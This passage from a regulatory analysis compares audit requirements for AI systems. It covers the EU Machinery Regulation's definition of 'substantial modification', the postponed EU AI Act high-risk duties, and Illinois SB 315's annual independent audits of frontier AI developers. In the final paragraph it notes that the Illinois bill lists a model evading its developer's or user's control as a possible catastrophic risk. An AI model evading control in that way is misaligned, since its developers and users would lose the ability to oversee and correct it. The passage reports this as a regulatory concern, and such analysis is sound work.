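The regulation's definition of a "substantial modification" is also too narrow to use for deciding when to repeat an audit. It covers only changes that the manufacturer didn't plan, that affect safety, and that require certain new protective measures. Planned fine-tuning could change all of an agent's skills without meeting this definition.

The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removed machinery from the products that these duties cover directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, explains that manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment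 under the AI Act.

Software agents outside machinery could still have high-risk duties if their use is on the list. The classification of safety components depends on the provider's stated purpose, and the amendment excludes functions that serve only automation or convenience. The amendment doesn't set a separate test for agents trained without a task reward.

Illinois has gone further on audits, but for a different kind of system. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires large developers of frontier AI to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. California and New York also have frontier AI laws, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

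An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits only of developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers general-purpose models trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The warehouse robot's policy isn't such a model, but a very large general-purpose model trained partly for control could be. The bill also lists a model evading its developer's or user's control as a possible source of catastrophic risk. But the annual audit checks whether the developer has followed the law's requirements, including the developer's own published safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to search for hazardous skills or set a standard of behaviour where the training reward provides none.
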